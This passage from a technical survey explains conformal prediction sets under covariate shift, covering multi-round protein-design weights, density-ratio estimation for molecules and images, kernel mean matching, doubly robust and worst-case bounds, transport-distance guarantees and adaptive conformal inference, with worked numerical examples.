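*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (Stanton, Maddox and Wilson, 2022) combined Bayesian optimisation with conformal prediction, drawing on work on feedback covariate shift. According to *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024), Stanton, Maddox and Wilson noted that a gap in the theory ruled out a formal coverage guarantee after the first round. The weights for feedback covariate shift assume that all the measured inputs are independent draws from one source distribution, but from the second round onwards,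 some of them are designs that an earlier model chose.

### Estimated ratios for drug molecules

For small molecules, the source distribution is often unknown too. A protein library may come from a machine that inserts random letters with fixed probabilities, but a collection of drug candidates reflects decades of choices by chemists, which no formula describes. The analyst therefore has to estimate the density ratio from the molecules themselves.

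Laghuvarapu, Lin and Sun (2023), in *Conformal Drug Property Prediction with Density Estimation under Covariate Shift*, estimate the calibration and test densities separately. They represent each molecule by either its embedding, a list of numbers inside a trained neural network that summarises the molecule, or its logits, the raw outputs that the network would convert into probabilities. For each set of molecules, kernel density estimation places a small bump at each molecule's position and adds the bumps together. Dividing one density by the other gives the ratio. In their illustration of 70% prediction sets, the resulting weights raise the threshold from 0.64 to 0.71.

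This method avoids estimating a density over all possible molecules by using summaries of them, such as logits, which can consist of very few numbers. The small number matters because Izbicki and colleagues found that dividing two separately estimated densities did badly with only ten input variables. But the summaries discard information, so the weights can't correct for a shift towards molecules that are toxic more often than others with the same logits. Even without that problem, coverage is guaranteed only in the limit of unlimited data.

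A classifier can use more information about each molecule. *Calibrated Weighted Rank Aggregation for Virtual Screening*, which ranks molecules by how likely they are to bind to the vitamin D receptor, describes a classifier whose 28 inputs are the 11 scores used for the ranking and 17 molecular properties, such as weight and number of rings. The classifier separates the calibration molecules, which the study treats as non-binders, from those the study has yet to assess. The study uses the resulting weights only to check its unweighted results.

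Ignoring the shift might not lower coverage in such cases. *Beyond Heuristics*, a study of uncertainty in predicted chemical properties, found signs that ordinary conformal sets may be too wide when new chemicals differ from the training data, and left weighted sets to future work. However, those chemicals were not chosen by an optimiser, which would tend to pick chemicals whose predicted properties are better than their true ones.

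### Several rounds of design

Laboratories rarely stop after one round. They measure the new proteins, retrain the model and design again, so each design depends on all the earlier results. Prinster and colleagues extended the weights to this case by going back to the pile of data points and asking in which orders they could have arrived. The weight of a point zᵢ is

(total probability of the orderings in which zᵢ comes last) / (total probability of all orderings).

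They prove that these weights give valid coverage for any joint distribution that has a density, however the data points depend on each other.

In repeated design, the distribution of outcomes given an input stays the same, so it cancels from every ordering. Suppose the initial proteins were drawn uniformly and the laboratory has since designed one protein, measured it and designed another. If zᵢ was the last design, any other protein zⱼ in the pile could have been the one before it. The weight of zᵢ is therefore proportional to

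q(xᵢ; all but i) · Σⱼ q(xⱼ; all but i and j).

The first factor is the probability that the latest policy picks xᵢ after training on all the other data. The sum is over the possible outcomes of the previous round. Each further round adds another sum inside this one.

For an arbitrary distribution, the analyst would have to evaluate every possible ordering of the data, and 37 points have about 10⁴³ orderings. Repeated design requires less computation because the initial n proteins are interchangeable and the model ignores the order of its training data. The amount of computation after t rounds is then proportional to (n + 1) · (n + 2) · … · (n + t), which still grows quickly. The table gives this product for 32 initial proteins. To reduce the computation, Prinster and colleagues include only the last few rounds.

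| Rounds | Every round included | Only the last three rounds included |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39,270 | 39,270 |
| 5 | 52 million | 46,620 |
| 10 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 68,880 |

In full conformal prediction, each term can also require a model trained on a different subset of the data, with its own normalising constant. Splitting the data helps here too, because if the calibration proteins never influence the models, each round's policy is fixed and its constant appears exactly once in the probability of every ordering. The constants then cancel, unlike when the analyst treats the pool as a mixture.

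Prinster and colleagues tested the shortened weights on the same library of fluorescent proteins. They started from 32 random sequences, used ridge regression with λ = 8, and designed one protein per round for five rounds. Weights that included the last two rounds kept coverage above the target for both colours. With the one-step weights of Fannjiang and colleagues, coverage fell below the target in the second, third and fourth rounds, and the intervals in those rounds were narrower than with the multi-round weights.

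They then used a neural network with 32 training and 32 calibration sequences, and continued for ten rounds. Including three rounds in the weights was enough to maintain coverage, and a fourth made almost no difference. This is encouraging because the shortened weights only approximate the full sum, and the guarantee applies only to the full sum. But some of the intervals were infinitely wide, which Prinster and colleagues acknowledge could be unacceptable in some applications.

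The longest test ran for 70 rounds on four datasets, including the airfoil data. The goal was to improve a model, so the policy favoured the inputs the model was most uncertain about. Weights that included three rounds maintained coverage on all four datasets. Unweighted sets, one-step weights and a method that adjusts its threshold after each hit or miss all lost coverage.

Prinster and colleagues changed the policy to prevent infinite intervals. A set based on one-step weights is infinite when the test point holds more than a share α of the total weight, so they capped exp(λ · u(x)) at the highest value that kept the test point's share below α. The cap requires no normalising constant, and it rises as calibration data accumulate. In the 70-round tests it prevented every infinite interval without reducing coverage, though on some datasets the model's error fell more slowly at first.

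## Images: corrections that do not estimate the whole ratio

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. Halving the error of a density ratio with that many inputs would take about 2^75,000 times as much data, according to the convergence result that Holzmann and Meister proved for ratios whose slope changes at a bounded rate. But prediction sets don't need the ratio to be right at every photograph, because coverage depends on it only through a single average, as Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*.

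Let c(x) be the probability that the prediction set for an image x contains its true label. Under covariate shift,

coverage under Q = E_P[w(X) · c(X)].

An analyst who replaces w with an estimate ŵ, rescaled to average 1 as the true ratio does, miscalculates the coverage by

E_P[(ŵ(X) − w(X)) · c(X)].

The error ŵ − w averages zero, so this expression is the covariance between the error and c. An error in the ratio does harm only if it tends to be higher or lower on images that the sets often miss than on other images.

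Suppose that 80% of the calibration photographs show daylight and 20% show night, and that these shares are reversed in deployment. The ratios are 0.25 and 4, as for the courier's two routes. If the sets cover 95% of day photographs and 70% of night ones, coverage falls from 90% to 75%. Suppose also that two cameras each took half of the day photographs and half of the night ones, and that coverage does not depend on the camera. An estimate that doubles the ratio for one camera and sets it to zero for the other is wrong for every photograph, yet it gives the correct coverage of 75%. An estimate of 0.375 for day and 3.5 for night is much closer to the true ratios, but gives 77.5%.

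*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) finds the same kind of covariance in large samples when the ratio has a known form with a few unknown parameters. Fitting those parameters partly on the calibration inputs can even make coverage less variable than using the true ratio would.

A more accurate ratio can give a worse estimate of the miss rate. Meghrazi and Li (2026), in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, fix the size of the prediction set, for example at three labels, and estimate how often it will miss the true label. Apart from some degenerate cases, their estimate is the share of the total weight that falls on calibration images whose labels the set missed. In tests with a shift towards hard inputs, improving the calibration of the classifier that supplied the weights reduced their average squared error but moved the estimated miss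 rate further from the true rate.

They then fitted the ratio to the model's scores for all candidate labels, sorted by size, instead of to the image or its embedding. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with added corruptions, sorted scores gave better estimates than embeddings for both models and all three set sizes they tried. But sorted scores discard information, as the logits of drug molecules do, so the estimated miss rate can still be too low when a model stays confident on corrupted images that it gets wrong.

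### Learning the threshold directly

Joshi and colleagues skip the separate ratio estimate and learn a threshold h(x) that varies with the image. They start from the pinball loss, which for a score s is

(1 − α)(s − h) if s ≥ h, and α(h − s) if s < h.

Raising the threshold a little increases this loss at a rate of α for each covered outcome and reduces it at a rate of 1 − α for each missed one. At the best h, a small change in the direction of any permitted function g leaves the average loss unchanged, so

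E_P[g(X) · (1{S ≤ h(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0,

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If one of the permitted functions is the density ratio itself, setting g = w gives coverage of exactly 1 − α under the target distribution. The analyst doesn't have to know which function it is.

For the courier firm, the permitted functions could be all functions that take one value for route A and another for route B. These include every ratio that depends only on the route, and the method amounts to calibrating each route separately. For images, Joshi and colleagues permit linear combinations of the features in the last layer of a trained network. There are many such features and the calibration set is limited, so minimising the pinball loss alone would overfit.

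They therefore add a penalty that pulls a multiple of the threshold, βh, towards the ratio. The penalty λ · E_P[(βh − w)²] seems to require w, but E_P[w · h] equals E_Q[h], so averages over source and target inputs are enough, as in least-squares importance fitting. The full loss is

L(h, β) = E_P[pinball loss of h] + λβ² · E_P[h(X)²] − 2λβ · E_Q[h(X)].

The first term requires labelled calibration images, but the other two need only unlabelled images from the source and the target. With λ = 0 the method estimates the 1 − α quantile of the score for each image. With a very large λ, h becomes proportional to the best available approximation of the ratio. So the method still involves some ratio estimation, and λ controls how much it learns about the ratio and how much it relies on the labelled scores instead.

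If w_H is the closest permitted function to the true ratio, Joshi and colleagues prove that with unlimited data

coverage ≥ 1 − α − √(E_P[(w(X) − w_H(X))²]).

The finite-sample bound replaces the square root with (1 − α) · E_P|w − w_H|, subtracts a further error that shrinks as the data grow, and adds a nonnegative term that can offset part of the loss. The further error does not depend explicitly on the number of features, but it contains constants that the analyst doesn't know, so the analyst can't use the bound to certify a particular set. The bound also gives no protection when the ratio has no pattern. In the example of a random half of all sequences, the ratio is 0 or 2 and the closest simple function is 1, so the penalty for 90% sets is 0.9 and the guarantee disappears.

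The image experiment used RxRx1, a collection of microscope pictures of cells from 51 laboratory experiments. The task is to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells received. Lighting and cell shape differ between experiments, but Joshi and colleagues assume that the relation between picture and treatment stays the same. They used a network that other researchers had trained on 37 of the experiments. They then took each of the remaining 14 in turn as the target, with the other 13 as the source. To choose λ without using any target labels, they tried ten values and kept the one whose solution came closest to satisfying the minimum conditions on held-out data.

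Without a correction, the coverage of 90% sets differed from 90% by an average of 5.36 percentage points over 50 random splits. Weighting by a ratio from logistic regression on the network's features reduced this only to 4.03 points, while the new method reduced it to 1.56, with sets of similar size. This is good evidence that the method can handle images on which a fitted ratio does poorly. But the average includes differences both above and below 90%, so it doesn't show how low coverage fell in the worst experiment.

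The method also stayed closer to its target than the others in a test on 1,994 American communities, where the task was to predict the violent crime rate from 127 inputs. Joshi and colleagues created the shift by splitting the communities at the median share of one racial group. The source and target communities therefore did not overlap in that input, so the density ratio did not exist. The good result must depend on the scores behaving similarly on both sides of the split, which the theory does not guarantee.

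### Matching averages of features

Kernel mean matching chooses the weights of the calibration points directly, so that their features have the same weighted averages as those of the target inputs. If φ(x) is the list of features of an input x, the analyst picks the weights wᵢ of n calibration inputs to minimise

‖(1/n) · Σ wᵢφ(xᵢ) − (1/m) · Σ φ(zⱼ)‖²,

where z₁ to z_m are the target inputs. The weights must lie between 0 and a limit B and average about 1. A kernel supplies the features implicitly, and there can be infinitely many of them, because the calculation requires only the similarity between each pair of inputs.

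This works if c(x), the chance that the set covers the outcome, is close to a linear combination of the features. Matching the average of every feature then approximately matches the average of c, even if the weights differ from the true density ratio. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) uses the same principle to check weights that an analyst has already chosen. Evidence that the averages agree limits the loss of coverage only if the features capture what the scores depend on.

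*KMM-CP* bounds the difference between actual and nominal coverage by three terms: a multiple of the remaining mismatch in the averages, an error for the part of c that the features can't express, and, at 95% confidence, about 6.2 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. Keeping the last term below five percentage points would require an effective sample size of about 15,500. The bound shows why both good matching and even weights matter, but it is too loose to certify coverage with calibration sets of ordinary size.

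Matching fails when overlap is poor. If all the calibration photographs show daylight and some target photographs show night, no weights on the calibration photographs can reproduce the target's average brightness. The selective version of the method therefore also gives each target input a number aⱼ between 0 and 1, multiplies φ(zⱼ) by it, and requires these numbers to average at least τ. The optimiser can then leave out target inputs that resemble nothing in the calibration data. The analyst discards the inputs with low aⱼ and repeats the matching for the rest.

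Discarded inputs get no prediction set, so they have to be handled another way. *KMM-CP* suggests that a hospital could pass them to a clinician. The experiments set τ to 0.5 and kept about half of the test cases. If only a fifth of the target had support in the calibration data, the same setting would make the method keep many unsupported inputs.

*KMM-CP* also leaves out the test point's own weight, so its thresholds are always finite, and only the selection step guards against very unusual inputs.

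The experiments were on molecules, not images, and used 64 features from a trained network. In each dataset, the test set was the 15% of molecules furthest from the centre. The table gives the average distance between actual and nominal coverage, in percentage points, over nominal levels from 50% to 90%.

| Property to predict | No weights | Ratio from logistic regression | Matching | Matching with selection |
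|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations (AMES) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxicity (Tox21) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Enters the brain (BBB-Martins) | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Affects the heart (hERG) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Blocks HIV (HIV) | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

On the HIV data, the ratio from logistic regression did worse than ignoring the shift, and matching halved the error. The selective method in the last column appears to do best, but it makes sets only for the molecules it keeps, which are the ones most like the calibration data, so some of its advantage may come from skipping hard cases. It was still off by more than 21 points on one dataset.

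### Combining a ratio with an outcome model

Doubly robust methods use an estimated ratio together with a model m(x) of the coverage probability c(x), and their error is small if either is accurate. Ai and Ren (2025), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, estimate the coverage at a given threshold t as

E_P[ŵ(X) · (1{S ≤ t} − m(X))] + E_Q[m(X)].

The second term is the model's prediction for the target inputs, which needs no labels. The first uses the labelled calibration data to measure how far the model is off, and weights the result towards the target. The analyst then takes the smallest threshold whose estimated coverage reaches 1 − α. (The estimate can dip as t rises, so Ai and Ren first adjust it to be non-decreasing.)

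With the true ratio, the expression would equal the true coverage whatever m is. Subtracting one from the other leaves the error

E_P[(ŵ(X) − w(X)) · (c(X) − m(X))].

The ratio's error and the model's error multiply because the ratio now weights only the model's errors. Where the model is right, a wrong ratio adds no error.

In the example with day and night photographs, true coverage is 75%. Suppose the analyst's ratios are 0.375 for day and 3.5 for night, which imply that night photographs make up 70% of the target instead of the true 80%. Suppose also that the model predicts coverage correctly for day photographs but predicts 80% for night photographs, where true coverage is 70%.

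- Weighting alone gives 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 77.5%.
- The model alone gives 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 83%.
- The combination gives 83% + 0.7 × (70% − 80%) = 76%.

The remaining error of one percentage point is the ten-point error in the share of night photographs times the ten-point error in the model.

Now suppose both the ratios and the model are poor. The classifier detects no shift, so every ratio is 1, and the model predicts 95% coverage for all photographs. The combined estimate is 95% + 0.2 × (70% − 95%) = 90%, the same as with no correction, so the analyst would accept sets that cover only 75%. A bad enough model can also make the estimate worse than weighting alone. With the earlier ratios of 0.375 and 3.5, a model that predicts 60% coverage for day and 100% for night gives an estimate of 81.5%, which is off by 6.5 points, compared with 2.5 for weighting alone.

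With images, the ratio and the outcome model are particularly at risk of failing together because they often use features from the same network. If those features don't capture blur, the classifier can't detect a shift toward blurred images and the outcome model can't predict the extra errors.

*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* presents one algorithm that splits the data between fitting and calibration, and another that uses all the data for both but requires extra conditions. On the cell images, Joshi and colleagues found that a doubly robust method was off by 2.62 points on average, compared with 4.03 for weighting alone. Their own method did better than both.

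### Worst-case sets

As with the random half of all sequences, an analyst who knows a limit B on the density ratio can avoid weights by dividing the allowed miss rate by B. In Pournaderi's example, a rare subgroup has the largest ratio, about 21. Keeping the target miss rate below 5% therefore requires a source miss rate below 5%/21, or 0.24%. A finite threshold then requires at least 419 calibration points, compared with 19 without a shift.

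The resulting sets are far too cautious in this example. The subgroup makes up only 0.05% of the source, so the target miss rate could not exceed about 1.2% even if the sets missed every member of it. Most of their permitted misses would still fall elsewhere, where the ratio is 0.99. Unlike the tail-average bounds for weighted sets, dividing by 21 does not account for how rarely the ratio is that large.

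For photographs, the main difficulty is obtaining an upper limit on the density ratio. The limit may be known if somebody built the target set by sampling from the source in known proportions. But a new camera can produce images that the old one never would, in which case the ratio has no finite limit.

Another kind of worst-case set assumes a limit on the divergence between source and target. If the sets miss a share a of source outcomes, the highest miss rate z under any target within ρ nats of KL divergence satisfies

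z · ln(z/a) + (1 − z) · ln((1 − z)/(1 − a)) = ρ.

The two courier policies are 0.83 nats apart. Guaranteeing 90% coverage for every target at that distance would require a source miss rate of about one in 100,000. If the ratio were known never to exceed 4, a rate of one in 40 would be enough. A limit on the average log ratio is so much weaker because it permits very large ratios on rare events such as misses.

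Joshi and colleagues included a worst-case method of this kind in their test on cell images. It was off by 5.25 points on average, hardly better than no correction. Ai and Ren argue that such methods protect unnecessarily against the change in inputs, which can be estimated from unlabelled target data. They use weights to correct for that change and keep the worst-case allowance for a change in outcomes given the input, which unlabelled data cannot reveal. For example, if the distribution of labels for any image changes by at most five percentage points in total variation, weighted sets calibrated at 95% still cover 90%. But the weights again require estimating a ratio, and the analyst has to guess the size of the allowance.

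### Transport distance

The transport distance between two distributions, also called the Wasserstein distance, is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. It is attractive for images because it remains finite even when the distributions do not overlap. If every picture becomes slightly brighter, the old and new distributions may have no picture in common, but the transport distance between them is small.

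A small transport distance does not imply that the density ratio is close to 1. Mittal and Gupta prove this with a uniform source distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. They divide the interval into 2n equal cells and let the target density alternate between 1 + a and 1 − a. Moving a/2 of the probability by one cell turns one distribution into the other, so the transport distance is at most a/(4n). With a = 0.5 and 2,000 cells, that is 0.000125. Adding cells brings the distance arbitrarily close to zero, but the ratio remains 1.5 in half of the cells and 0.5 in the others, and the total variation distance remains 0.25. If the prediction sets miss 10% of source outcomes, all in the cells with the higher density, they miss 15% of target outcomes.

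Transport bounds exclude this case by assuming that the score changes slowly with the input. Mittal and Gupta show that if moving an input by a distance d changes its score by at most L · d, and the density of the scores just below the threshold is at most κ, then coverage falls by at most

2 · √(κ · L · transport distance).

L can be very large for a neural network that takes raw pixels, because a tiny change to an image can change the network's answer. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) therefore measures the transport distance between the source and target distributions of the scores. This reduces the comparison from thousands of dimensions to one, and the bound applies even if the distribution of outcomes for a given input changes.

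But computing a score requires an outcome, so an analyst without target labels has to approximate or bound the target scores. The guarantee is also weak for small shifts. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each rises by 0.01, the coverage of 90% sets falls by one percentage point, while Mittal and Gupta's formula allows for a fall of 20 points.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) instead bounds the coverage gap averaged over all nominal levels from 0 to 100%. Computing this bound requires only samples of scores, but the gap can be large at the 90% level the analyst uses even when the average is small.

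### Adjusting after each outcome

If true labels arrive soon after the predictions, an analyst can correct the sets without knowing anything about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021) proposed a simple rule for this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. The method keeps a working miss rate αₜ and updates it after each prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the set missed the label and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the working rate, so the next set is larger, and each hit raises it slightly.

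Adding up T updates and rearranging gives

average miss rate = α + (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT).

The working rate can't fall far below zero. Once it reaches zero, the set contains every label, so there are no misses and the rate rises again. For α = α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the working rate never falls below −0.045, so the miss rate over 1,000 images is at most 0.1 + 0.145/50, or 10.3%. This bound holds for any sequence of images and labels, including one an opponent chooses.

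The guarantee applies only to the average over time, not to the next image. With these settings, three misses at the start push the working rate below zero, and the next eight sets contain every possible label. Such sets are useless, but they can offset the misses in the average. A smaller γ makes the sets steadier but slows the correction. With γ = 0.005, the formula permits a miss rate of about 40% over the first 70 images. Prinster and colleagues saw a method of this kind lose coverage in tests of that length.

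The rule also depends on labels that may arrive late or never. A website can record within seconds whether a visitor clicked on a picture, but the true diagnosis for a medical scan can take months. Until the labels arrive, the prediction sets stay as they were before the shift.
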